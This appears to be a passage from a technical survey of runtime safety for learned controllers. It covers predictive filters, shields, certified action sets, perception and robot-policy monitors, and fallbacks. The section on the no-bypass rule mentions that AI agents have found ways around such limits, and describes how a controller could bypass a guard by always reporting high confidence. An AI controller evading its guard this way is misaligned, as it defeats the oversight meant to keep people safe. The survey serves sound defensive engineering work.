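If no such plan exists, the filter keeps following the plan from an earlier period until the machine reaches the terminal set, where the terminal controller can take over. Black-Box Simplex also relies on a stored plan, but it accepts or rejects the proposed command without changing it. When the example car is 20 metres away and the primary controller proposes holding the car's speed, Black-Box Simplex would reject the command and start braking fully. The predictive filter would find a plan that begins with braking at 0.98 m/s² and then brakes fully, which is almost the same result as the barrier function gave.

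Wabersich and Zeilinger designed the filter for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The program can use any learning algorithm, because the filter examines only the program's commands. They argue that keeping a machine safe is generally easier than controlling it well, so it makes sense to solve the two problems separately.

The filter may estimate its model of the machine from data, so the real state can differ from the planned one. Wabersich and Zeilinger surround each planned path with a tube that widens over time and contains the true path with a chosen probability. The filter plans with tighter limits so that the whole tube stays within the real ones. This keeps the machine safe with the chosen probability if the model's uncertainty is estimated correctly. In their simulated example, a pendulum had to swing upright without overshooting,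 although the initial data covered only positions near the bottom.

In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail, because a disturbance may push the machine into a state from which no plan meets all the limits. They add a second planning problem, which allows violations at a penalty and therefore always has a solution. Its plans lead the machine back to states where the original filter works. This helps a machine that can tolerate a brief violation, such as a tank that gets slightly too warm, but not a car that is already too close to an obstacle to stop in time.

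### Shields

Shields serve the same purpose for controllers that choose from a list of separate actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield before learning starts, from a safety requirement and a simplified model of the environment. They write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen.

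Software then treats the result as a game in which, each turn, the environment makes any move the model allows and the controller responds with an action. The software finds the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the system in this region. The winning region is therefore the recoverable set for a world with a finite number of states.

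One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. With the valve open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. If the valve opened at 94 litres and nobody drew any water, 6 litres could flow in before it could close, and the tank would be full. The controller can meanwhile learn to save energy, which the shield's model does not cover. The game for this tank has 602 states.

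A shield can act before the controller chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice. A shield that acts afterwards works even if the controller is already finished and has no information about the shield. The controller can also rank actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the requirement and blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. Both results depend on the model. If the environment departs from it, the situation counts as won in the game, so the shield no longer guarantees anything. For example, if a faulty pump delivered 3 litres per second, the tank could overflow after the valve opened at 93 litres.

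A controller trained with a shield still needs the shield after training. When the shield replaces an unsafe action during training, the controller can receive either a penalty for its own choice or the reward that the replacement earned. If it receives the reward, it may never learn to avoid the unsafe action. A penalty will probably teach it to avoid the action, but does not guarantee this. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield active after training in both cases.

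*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports experiments in which the learning program saw only part of its surroundings. The shielded programs never violated the safety requirement, unlike the unshielded ones, and they also learned faster. When the researchers gradually removed the shield, performance stayed close to that of programs that kept it. This is encouraging for training, but it doesn't guarantee that a program will be safe without its shield.

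Shielding tools have become easier to use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates the model of a small grid world with a single call and computes the shield once, before training. In one test world the ground is slippery and the agent has to avoid lava, so the shield uses a threshold for the probability of touching it. In another, the shield is computed for the worst possible moves by an adversary. The software can generate these models because a grid world is itself a program with known rules. For a car in traffic, someone still has to write the model and show that it leaves out nothing dangerous.

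### Why testing actions one by one fails

Because none of these filters uses any information about how the primary controller works, engineers can sometimes retrain or replace the controller without redoing the safety argument. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) try to state exactly when this is possible. Their preprint is an unreviewed draft, marked version 0.5, with proofs but no experiments.

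An action is viable if it keeps the machine safe for now and leaves the fallback able to take over afterwards. A Simplex decision module checks the same condition. But a real guard has only noisy measurements of the state, so it will sometimes accept an action that is not viable.

Suppose that a guard tests each proposed action separately and accepts a non-viable one with probability α = 0.05. The primary controller proposes an action, and if the guard rejects it, the controller proposes another. Many planning programs work like this, including those that generate a batch of candidates and use one that passes. Now suppose that none of the candidates is viable and that the errors in the tests are independent. The guard rejects all k candidates with probability (1 − α)^k, so it lets a non-viable action through with probability

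1 − (1 − α)^k.

This is 0.05 for one candidate, 0.40 for 10 and 0.92 for 50. The increase comes from repeated attempts and doesn't require a malicious controller. A new controller that makes more attempts than the old one would therefore be more dangerous behind the same guard, even if its individual proposals were no worse.

The size of the effect depends on how the guard's errors are related. If the guard is wrong about either all the candidates or none of them, the probability of a failure stays at 0.05 however many there are. If its errors never coincide, the probability is kα for k attempts, so 20 attempts make a failure certain. Engineers could limit the controller to 50 attempts and test each at α = 0.001, which keeps the probability at or below 0.05 however the errors are related. But the stricter test would also reject more harmless actions, and the guard would have to enforce the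 limit.

### Certifying a whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues propose that the guard should instead certify a set of permitted actions before it considers any proposal. If the probability that this set contains even one non-viable action is at most α, then the probability of executing a non-viable proposal is also at most α, however many attempts the controller makes and however it chooses among the permitted actions.

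They also prove that no weaker condition is enough for a guarantee that covers every controller. Such a guarantee must cover a controller that is designed to cause harm and has access to the machine's true state. This controller picks a non-viable action whenever the certified set contains one, so it succeeds exactly as often as the set is faulty. The proof is about non-viable actions rather than accidents. Some non-viable actions would turn out to be harmless, so a system without a sound set may still be safe for other reasons.

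The guard builds the set by working out which states are consistent with its measurements, then permitting only actions that are viable in all of them. Suppose the example car measures a distance of 20 metres, and the error is at most half a metre in all but one measurement in a thousand. The guard must allow for the distance being as short as 19.5 metres, so it certifies every command that brakes at about 3 m/s² or harder. With an exact measurement, 0.98 m/s² would have been enough, about a third as much.

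The guard classifies every proposal correctly if the measurement is within its stated error. A larger error may cause it to misclassify many proposals, but occurs once in a thousand measurements, regardless of how many proposals the guard checks. The guard can therefore check proposals one at a time, provided it compares each with the same set.

A similar mistake can occur in the state estimate. Suppose engineers compute a 95 percent interval for each of 13 state variables. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 13 intervals contain the true values is only 0.51. Widening each interval from 1.96 to about 2.89 standard errors restores 95 percent for the whole set, whether or not the errors are independent, but the guard can then certify fewer actions.

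### The no-bypass rule and the certified fallback

A sound certified set helps only if the controller cannot act outside it. Wan and colleagues therefore require the machine to execute a proposed action only if it belongs to the set, and otherwise to switch to the fallback. The controller must have no other route to the motors or brakes. If it could sometimes bypass the check, the guarantee would not cover those times, however good the check was. AI agents have already found ways around limits of this kind.

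The rule also covers the controller's influence on the guard. For example, if the guard skips its check when the controller reports high confidence, a controller that always reports high confidence can bypass the check, even though every command still passes through the guard. Letting the guard narrow its certified set to the actions the controller suggested is harmless, because narrowing can't add a non-viable action.

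The fallback gives the guard something to do when it can certify nothing. As in Simplex, engineers have to verify it before deployment. Wan and colleagues write η for the risk that this verification is wrong or that the fallback fails anyway. Over T decisions, the probability of a safety violation is then at most

α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η,

where α₁ is the risk of a faulty set at the first decision, and so on. The bound is the same for every controller, including one that engineers swap in halfway through. A worse controller makes the guard call the fallback more often, so the machine gets less work done.

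At ten decisions per second, the sum covers 36,000 decisions an hour, so a risk of one in a million for each would allow a violation probability of up to 3.6 percent per hour. To meet the aviation target of one failure in 10⁹ hours this way, the risk per decision would have to be below 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Alternatively, engineers can look for an estimator whose stated range contains the true state throughout the hour, except with some small probability Γ. If the guard derives the set of permitted actions from that range without further randomness, the bound shrinks to Γ + η. This derivation adds no risk of its own, but the estimator has to be extremely reliable.

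### Situations the guard cannot tell apart

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on what any guard can achieve with imperfect information. Suppose that an action is viable in one situation and not in another. Let β be the probability that the guard wrongly withholds the action in the first situation, and α the probability that it certifies a faulty set in the second. Let δ measure how well the guard's information separates the two. If the readings follow the same distribution in both situations, δ is 0, and if they never overlap, δ is 1. Then

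α + β + δ ≥ 1.

In the harmless situation, the guard permits the action with probability 1 − β. By the definition of δ, the probability of any event that depends only on the guard's information differs by at most δ between the two situations. The guard therefore permits the action in the dangerous situation with probability at least 1 − β − δ. Permitting it there is a failure, so this probability cannot exceed α.

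Suppose an object on the road 20 metres ahead is either an empty plastic bag or a concrete block, and the primary controller proposes to hold the car's speed. In poor visibility, δ might be 0.2. If the guard then lets the car drive on for 95 percent of bags, it also lets it drive on for at least 75 percent of blocks. If it lets the car drive on for at most 1 percent of blocks, it has to intervene for at least 79 percent of bags. Letting the car drive on for 95 percent of bags and only 1 percent of blocks would require a δ of at least 0.94.

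This limit applies to any guard that uses the same readings, so a better algorithm cannot overcome it. More readings can help, but slowly. Suppose a sensor's average readings for the two objects differ by a tenth of the standard deviation of its noise, and the noise is normally distributed. A bound in the preprint then shows that δ is at most 0.05 times the square root of the number of readings. Reaching 0.94 would take at least 354 readings, or about 35 seconds at ten per second, but the car reaches the object in 1.3 seconds. If the sensor responds identically to both objects, no number of readings will help, and the car needs a different sensor.

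A machine with imperfect sensors can be safe despite this limit. Engineers can sometimes rule out the dangerous situation beforehand, for instance by running the car only on a closed track that staff have cleared. The guard can also choose an action that is viable in both situations, which here could be braking at 1 m/s² for the next period. If no such action exists, it has to use the fallback. Where a regulator accepts a stated level of risk, the guard may also take risks up to that level. In every other case, the car has to brake to stay safe, even if the object turns out to be a plastic bag.

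### How much the guarantee assumes

Wan and colleagues treat Simplex, control barrier filters and shields as special cases of their scheme. For example, a Simplex guard with perfect information about the state has no estimation risk, so only η remains. The drawback of this generality is that every quantity in the bound has to hold for all possible controllers.

This requirement is hardest to meet for the state estimate. A lidar with a known maximum error meets it, because the lidar's error does not depend on which controller is driving. An error range that engineers calibrated on journeys with one controller is not enough, because a new controller may take the car to places, speeds and angles where the errors are larger. The same problem affects any filter whose model of the world comes from training data. Terrosi and colleagues' objection that coverage depends on the mix of hazards is therefore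 compatible with the theorem. Coverage is an average over the hazards that one controller creates, but the theorem requires a bound that holds for the worst of them, so engineers who have measured only the average cannot use the theorem.

The fallback raises a similar difficulty, which the preprint leaves to the people who certify it. Suppose emergency braking causes a rear-end collision once in 10,000 uses. This hardly matters if the controller triggers it once a month, but a controller that triggers it 100 times an hour could cause a collision about every 100 hours. To cover every controller, η has to allow for the one that triggers the fallback most often. Otherwise a retrained controller can make the car more dangerous even though the guard never accepts a non-viable action.

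The theorem also covers only a single guard on a single route to the actuators. If one guard checked the steering and another the brakes, each might certify commands whose safety depends on what the other permits. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that such a system would require redoing the risk accounting.

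## Detecting that a learned component is failing

Simplex switches, action filters and shields check commands against a model of the machine, which requires accurate information about the machine's surroundings. In a car, a neural network usually supplies some of this information, such as the locations of pedestrians in camera images. If the network misses a pedestrian, a guard that relies on it will approve a command that drives the car into them. Researchers have therefore built monitors that watch the learned component itself and raise an alarm when it is probably wrong.

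These monitors can't apply a simple rule like the braking-distance formula. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of emergency braking. A car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle, and a laser measurement of distance doesn't distinguish the two. A camera image does, but nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The monitor also doesn't have the right answer while the car is driving, so it has to look for indirect signs of error.

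### What a monitor can observe

A monitor separate from the network can examine the network's input, internal activations or output. It can also examine a robot's behaviour over time.

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, describe an input monitor for a network that reads road signs. They start with clear images and add haze and blur at various strengths. Haze of strength ε changes each pixel x to (1 − ε)x + εC, where C is the colour of the fog. Five strengths of each effect would give 25 degraded copies of the image set. They measure the sign reader's accuracy on each copy and label the copy accordingly. In their example, the car may drive normally if accuracy is above 70 percent, has to limit its speed between 70 and 40 percent, and has to stop or hand over to a human below 40 percent. A second network, the monitor,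 then learns to predict the label from a single image.

The label describes a whole set of images, so the monitor estimates how bad the conditions are, not whether the network has misread a particular sign. With these thresholds, the network could misread almost three signs in ten under conditions that count as normal.

Activations are the numbers a network's neurons produce while processing an input. Outside-the-Box, a method by Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, records the activations in one layer for all the training images of a class, such as cats, and finds the smallest box that contains them. If the network calls a new image a cat but its activations lie outside the cat box, the monitor rejects the answer.

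The boxes become too large if they include training images that the network gets wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) found 127 such images among the 50,000 used to train one network. Leaving such images out raised the average share of errors the monitor detected from 75 to 77 percent, while the share of its alarms that were correct stayed at about 68 percent.

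*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check on activations, which tests whether they contain the features that the last stage of the network relies on. Suppose a landing system estimates an aircraft's position mainly from the edges of the runway. If no runway edge registers in the activations, the monitor discards the estimate, even if the image looks normal and the estimate plausible.

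The simplest output monitor uses the network's own uncertainty. A classifier gives each possible class a score, and the scores add up to one. The monitor rejects the answer if the highest score is too low. But Ferreira and colleagues warn that neural networks are overconfident and can give a wrong answer a high score. Another approach is to train several networks on the same task and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty.

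Consistency checks compare outputs that ought to agree. For example, a camera and a lidar should detect the same car, and a pedestrian should not appear in the middle of an empty road from one frame to the next. These checks don't need the right answer, but they can't detect an error that all the compared outputs share.

### Unfamiliar input and wrong output

Many monitors look for out-of-distribution input, meaning input that differs from the training data, on the assumption that a network should do well on familiar input and badly on everything else. Guérin and colleagues object that a network can handle unfamiliar images correctly and can fail on images that closely resemble its training data. They argue that monitors should detect the inputs a network gets wrong, which they call out of model scope.

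Their example is a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It classified 93.7 percent of the original test images correctly. When the researchers raised the brightness to two, three and four times the original, its accuracy fell to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 percent. No single brightness marks the point where an image becomes unfamiliar. If a monitor rejected every image at double brightness, it would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

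Guérin and colleagues then tested how many errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar input would catch. They could simulate one because they had assembled the test data and knew which images were unfamiliar. They paired each of three standard image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Some sets contained new kinds of objects, some contained blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and others contained images altered to deceive the network. Testing two networks on each pairing gave 54 cases.

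The perfect detector missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in most cases, even with new kinds of objects, which the network always gets wrong. The missed errors were on familiar images. The detector missed more with degraded images and deliberate attacks.

These figures probably overstate the detector's performance, because a large share of the test images were unfamiliar. If a network with 93.7 percent accuracy on familiar images saw 10,000 of them and 100 images of new objects, it would make 630 errors on the familiar images and 100 on the new ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar input would catch only the 100 errors on new objects, or 14 percent of all errors.

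Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on the goal. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of the networks' errors, but it showed no such advantage in detecting unfamiliar images. So an engineer who chooses a monitor for how well it detects unfamiliar images may not get the one that detects the most errors. Later papers have adopted this distinction between unfamiliarity and error. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is familiar. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes unfamiliarity as at best a rough proxy for error.

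### The Dependability Cage

Detecting unfamiliar situations has another use, which this criticism does not affect. Test results are weak evidence of how a system will behave outside the tested conditions, and a novelty monitor can indicate when the system has left those conditions.

The Dependability Cage, an architecture for automated vehicles, combines a novelty monitor with one that checks behaviour against a specification. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021) calls these the quantitative and qualitative monitors, respectively. The specification monitor checks whether the vehicle's behaviour is correct and safe, assuming that the requirements cover its current situation. The novelty monitor checks whether developers trained or tested the system in situations like the current one. The two complement each other because meeting the specification is little evidence of correct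 behaviour in a situation its writers did not foresee, and the vehicle can still behave incorrectly in a familiar one.

The versions of this design in *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) and *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles used for Last-mile Delivery* (2023) have a specification monitor but no novelty monitor.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) implements both for a car's perception system and renames them the Function Monitor and the Anomaly Monitor. The Function Monitor compares the objects that different networks detect and requires a majority of the networks to confirm each one. It considers only objects in a zone around the car that depends on its speed, steering angle and braking distance, because a disagreement about a distant object is rarely urgent. The Anomaly Monitor uses neural networks that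 learn what ordinary camera images look like and flag images that deviate.

The researchers tested each monitor in a car park with a Volkswagen ID.3. To test the Function Monitor, they attached a poster of a car to a box and placed the box on the road. The camera network classified it as a truck, while the lidar network assigned it no class. The monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop. It could not identify which network was wrong, because two networks that disagree provide no majority.

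In a test of the Anomaly Monitor, a person lay down in the car's path. The training data contained pedestrians but none lying on the ground, so the monitor raised an alarm and the car stopped. The researchers then retrained the perception network with the recorded images. In a second run, the network recognised the person, and the monitor did not raise an alarm or trigger an emergency stop. In that case, the car's ordinary planning software has to stop for the person.

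These tests show that both monitors can work on a real car, but not how often they do, because Aslam and colleagues evaluated them only qualitatively. The researchers also did not test the planned switch from the neural networks to a simpler perception system without machine learning.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

The share of errors that a monitor detects is not enough to judge it by, because some errors are harmless, some alarms come too late, and some alarms cause accidents. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that take this into account. They give each situation a safety score S, which reflects how safely it turns out, and a mission score M, which reflects how much of its task the machine completes. The measures are averages over all test situations:

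- safety gain = S with the monitor − S without it
- residual hazard = S with perfect perception − S with the monitor
- availability cost = M without the monitor − M with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard that the network's errors create without a monitor.

Suppose a car approaches 100 pedestrian crossings and its network makes an error at 10 of them. The monitor raises an alarm at 8 of those 10 crossings and at 9 of the 90 where the network is right.

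Engineers could score the monitor by errors alone. S is then 0 for an undetected error and 1 otherwise, while M is 0 for a false alarm and 1 otherwise. The monitor raises the average S from 0.90 to 0.98, because only two errors remain undetected. The safety gain is therefore 0.08, the residual hazard 0.02 and the availability cost 0.09. Dividing the safety gain by the error rate of 0.10 gives the detection rate of 80 percent, and dividing the availability cost by 0.90 gives the false alarm rate of 10 percent.

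Now suppose the engineers score what happens to the car. S is 0 for a collision and 1 otherwise, and M is 1 only if the car passes the crossing without an emergency stop or a collision. Only 4 of the 10 errors would lead to a collision, because the other pedestrians are standing on the pavement. The monitor fails to detect one of these 4 and detects another too late, and one of its 9 false alarms causes a rear-end collision, so there are 3 collisions with the monitor and 4 without it. The car passes 96 crossings normally without the monitor and 82 with it, because there are 17 alarms and one collision without an alarm.

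| Scored by | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Collisions and completed crossings | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

The monitor averts 2 of the 4 collisions that the network would cause, so its coverage is 50 percent. The safety gain is lower because it also includes the collision that the monitor causes.

Guerin and colleagues found a similar gap in simulations of a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times, with image disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels. Their monitor stopped the car if the image contrast was too low or if detected objects changed implausibly between frames. When scored by errors, the monitor had a safety gain of 0.187 and a residual hazard of 0.060, so it removed about three quarters of the hazard. When scored by accidents, both figures were 0.075, so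 it prevented only half of the accidents. The availability cost rose from 0.065 to 0.8, because a single alarm ended the trip. The accident figures are rough, since only about eight of the 53 runs would have ended in an accident without the monitor.

The effect of false alarms can be even larger for a drone that has to make an emergency landing in a city. If the monitor rejects every landing area that the network suggests, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is, so rejecting a good landing area can put people at risk. The monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 when scored by whether it recognised unsafe areas, but only 0.108 when scored by the safety of the place where the drone came down. Guerin and colleagues note that the gain can be negative when the monitor rejects good areas.

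### A fast check and a slow check for robots

For a robot that manipulates objects, the learned component is often a policy, a network that turns camera images directly into movements. There may be no list of detected objects to check, and a single odd movement doesn't necessarily ruin the task. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), therefore tracks the robot's behaviour over a whole attempt. It combines a fast check for erratic behaviour with a slow check for lack of progress.

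Many policies plan several movements ahead, and the fast check, STAC, compares successive plans where they overlap. Suppose a policy plans 16 movements, carries out 8 and then makes a new plan. The last 8 movements of the old plan and the first 8 of the new one cover the same period, so they should be similar. If the old plan goes round an obstacle on the left and the new one goes round it on the right, the robot may hit it.

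STAC draws a batch of possible plans each time and computes a statistical distance between the old batch and the new one. It uses batches because these policies choose at random among reasonable movements, so comparing just two plans would cause false alarms. STAC adds up the distances over the attempt and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. The total also reveals a robot that is slightly jittery throughout.

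A robot can also fail without behaving erratically, for example by standing still or by placing an object neatly in the wrong spot. The slow check sends a video of the attempt to a vision-language model, a general AI model that processes images and text (GPT-4o in most of the tests). The prompt describes the task and gives the elapsed time and the time limit. The model then classifies the attempt as fine or failing. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply, which is too slow to prevent a collision but usually fast enough for a robot that is stuck. Sentinel raises an alarm if either check detects a failure.

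In one simulated task, two robots had to close a box. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts under the training conditions and 41 percent when Agia changed the size of the box. Most failures were erratic. STAC detected 99 percent of them, with false alarms in 6 percent of successful attempts. The video check detected 77 percent, with false alarms in 9 percent. Together they detected all failures, with false alarms in 13 percent. When GPT-4o received a single image instead of a video, it classified every attempt as a failure.

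Agia also tested detectors that compare the camera images with those from earlier successful attempts. All three versions raised an alarm in every successful attempt with the changed boxes. This supports Guérin and colleagues' distinction, because the boxes looked unfamiliar but the policy could often still close them. Other detectors came close to STAC in this task. One, which measured how well the policy's own generation process could reconstruct its planned movements over time, reached 95 percent accuracy, compared with 96 percent for STAC. STAC's advantage was clearer in a task where the robot could push an object in several equally good ways. It was the only method to exceed 90 percent balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of successes without an alarm) in that task.

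In tasks where the robots mostly failed by making no progress, STAC detected only 44 percent of failures. Adding the video check raised this to 93 percent and increased the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

Agia also tested the monitor on ten successful and ten failed attempts by a real robot to push a chair under a table. The detection time is the time from the start of an attempt to the alarm.

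| Detector | Failures detected | False alarms | Mean time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the policy's output | 60% | 10% | 10.7 s |
| Smallest distance between successive plans | 70% | 20% | 9.5 s |
| STAC | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
| GPT-4o video check | 90% | 0% | 12.9 s |
| Sentinel (both checks) | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |

Ten failures is a small sample, since a monitor that detects only 74 percent of failures would still catch all ten in about one of every 20 such tests. Agia also points out that Sentinel detects failures as they happen and does not predict them, so some alarms may come too late to prevent damage.

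### Setting the alarm threshold

STAC produces a score, and the robot stops when that score exceeds a threshold. Agia sets the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that calculates it from a sample of successful attempts.

Suppose engineers record the highest score in each of 50 successful attempts and use the second highest of these 50 values as the threshold. If the next successful attempt comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 2/51, or about 3.9 percent. This argument works for any score, whatever its distribution.

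The sample size limits how low a false alarm rate engineers can guarantee. With ten successful attempts, as in the chair test, the lowest possible bound is 1/11, or about 9 percent, even with the threshold set at the highest value. Engineers need at least 19 successful attempts to guarantee a rate of at most 5 percent. The bound applies to each attempt separately, so at a rate of 5 percent, a robot that makes 500 successful attempts a day could have 25 false alarms a day.

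The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the attempts, including the new one, are equally likely to have occurred in any order. This holds if the attempts are independent and take place under the same conditions, but not if the lighting changes or the robot gets a new task. Engineers want a monitor largely because conditions may change, but the guarantee does not apply when they do.

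Conformal prediction calibrated only on successful attempts gives no guarantee about missed failures. A monitor that scored attempts at random would meet a 5 percent limit on false alarms but detect only about 5 percent of failures. To bound the share of missed failures, engineers would need a sample of failed attempts that resemble future failures.

Many detectors vary the threshold over the course of an attempt, because scores may normally be higher while the robot grasps an object than while it moves its arm through empty space. Engineers then have to set the whole threshold curve at once, because false alarms would add up if they set a separate limit for each moment. *SAFE* (2025) uses functional conformal prediction, which builds a band that has a chosen probability of containing the entire score curve of a new successful attempt. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses a constant threshold instead,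 because a varying threshold is hard to apply to tasks whose length varies a lot, such as one of its tests with a drawer.

### Detectors for vision-language-action policies

SAFE and VLA-FAIL detect failures in vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and can therefore perform many different tasks. Exchangeability is harder to achieve for these policies because a user can ask for a task that nobody tried during calibration.

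SAFE trains a small additional network, called a probe, to estimate the risk of failure from the policy's hidden states, its internal activations while it processes the images and the instruction. *SAFECAST* (2026) keeps this design and leaves the policy unchanged, but changes the data used to train the probe and set its threshold. The aim is to make the detector work when the images or instructions differ from those in training.

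*FailureSpot* (2026) tries to identify when a failure begins, not only whether the attempt fails. It scores each moment separately and measures how early and how accurately the detector responds. It sets the detector's threshold using successful attempts at tasks the detector has already seen, then tests the detector on new tasks. The conformal guarantee does not cover new tasks, so the false alarm rate on them can only be found by testing.

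Most of these systems could combine several detectors, and how they do so affects when they raise an alarm. Like Sentinel, VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either of its two detectors does. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) presents FIPER, which raises an alarm only if a check on the observations and a check on the actions both do, so an unusual image does not stop the robot if its actions look normal.

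Suppose two detectors each catch 80 percent of failures and raise false alarms in 10 percent of successful runs, and that they err independently. Raising an alarm when either detector fires catches 96 percent of failures but causes false alarms in 19 percent of successful runs. Requiring both to fire lowers the false alarm rate to 1 percent but lowers the detection rate to 64 percent. VLA-FAIL's rule, which needs only one detector to fire, seems better where a missed failure could injure someone. FIPER's rule, which needs both, seems better where stopping is expensive and failures do little harm.

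### Predicting whether a humanoid can still recover

By the time a monitor detects that a policy is failing, the fallback may no longer be able to help. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a monitor to estimate the recoverable set of a particular fallback. The robot is the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, which uses a walking policy as its primary controller and a separate balancing policy as its fallback.

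The monitor gives each state a value V, based on a function g that is negative or zero when the robot stands still and upright, and positive otherwise. V is the lowest value that g is expected to reach within the next three seconds if the balancing policy takes over now. A low V means that the robot will probably regain its balance. The state has 69 variables, far too many to compute V on a grid, so a neural network learns V from simulated runs.

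It is hard to collect enough runs that start near the limit of what the robot can recover from, because ordinary runs rarely reach it. The researchers can't place the simulated robot in arbitrary poses, because its feet might end up inside the floor and the simulator would produce meaningless results. They therefore train another policy, the explorer, to move the robot into states where the monitor's prediction is uncertain but the robot may still be able to recover. The balancing policy then takes over, and the outcome becomes new training data. After 30 rounds, which took about six hours, the monitor recognised 89 percent of the recoverable states in a test with unusually strong pushes, up from 67 percent at the start. About 94 percent of the states it classified as recoverable really were.

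In use, the monitor calls the balancing policy if V exceeds −0.2 or if its uncertainty is too high. It thus treats unfamiliar states as unrecoverable, because its estimate of V may be far too optimistic there. This caution somewhat limits the robot's freedom of movement.

Feng and colleagues simulated 4,096 walks for each maximum push duration. They used a healthy walking policy and a degraded one with very noisy and sometimes missing sensor data.

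| Walking policy | Longest push | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Walks with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.05 s | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Healthy | 0.15 s | 3.0% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Healthy | 0.30 s | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Degraded | no push | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| Degraded | 0.30 s | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

The monitor helped most with the degraded policy, where it cut falls by more than half. But it also interrupted more than 90 percent of the walks under that policy, although most would not have ended in a fall. With the healthy policy, it raised no false alarms when there were no pushes or only short ones. Another monitor, whose training did not account for the time remaining, raised false alarms in more than 86 percent of these cases.

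Feng and colleagues report that the monitor predicted every fall, but with the healthy policy and the longest pushes, it reduced falls by only 27 percent. A monitor can therefore detect every failure and still prevent few of them if the fallback is too weak or the alarm comes too late. The researchers attribute the remaining falls mainly to the strong random variation in their simulation and expect fewer on a real robot. They demonstrated the monitor on a real G1 but did not report failure rates.

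Under the longest pushes, the average warning time was 0.58 seconds, measured from a confident prediction of a fall (V of 0.9 or more) until the robot's torso hit the ground. After such a prediction, balancing will probably fail, but the robot may have time to fall in a less harmful way.

The monitor's thresholds are uncalibrated, so there is no guaranteed limit on its false alarms or missed falls. Conformal prediction might help, because the simulator can produce as many falls as engineers need. They could use a sample of these falls to set a threshold that bounds the share the monitor misses. The bound would hold on a real robot only if the robot's falls resembled the simulated ones.

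## What happens after an alarm: fallbacks, exception handling and return to normal

After an alarm, a machine can hand control to another policy, as the humanoid's monitor does. It can also retry the action, look for another way to reach its goal, continue with reduced capabilities, ask a person for help, or stop. These last five responses are listed from the one that preserves the most of the task to the one that preserves the least. The responses also depend on different parts of the machine, and an alarm may mean that some part isn't working.

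### From retrying to stopping

A retry preserves the whole task. It works if the cause of the failure was temporary and the failed attempt did no lasting damage. If a robot arm fails to pick up a cup in 30 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of three failures in a row is 2.7 percent. But if the gripper slips because the cup is wet, it will probably slip every time. The arm also has to start each retry from wherever the cup has rolled, whereas a recovery block restores the earlier state before trying again. Finally, the arm needs a way to detect whether the retry succeeded and a limit on the number of attempts.

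Replanning keeps the goal but changes the steps. It requires a working planner, enough time to run it and an accurate local model. If the first plan failed because the local model was wrong, a second plan based on the same model may fail too.

Some robots now plan with language models, which can propose sensible steps, such as moving a box aside to reach the cup behind it, for a task that nobody programmed. But they may also propose steps that the arm can't carry out. Text2Motion, a planner in Agia's dissertation, therefore also checks whether the steps are geometrically feasible. Agia estimates a plan's chance of success by multiplying the estimates for its steps. Three steps with a 90 percent chance each would give 73 percent, while two steps with chances of 95 and 60 percent would give 57 percent, so the longer plan would be better. The feasibility check proved necessary in tasks where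 one step affects whether a later one is physically possible.

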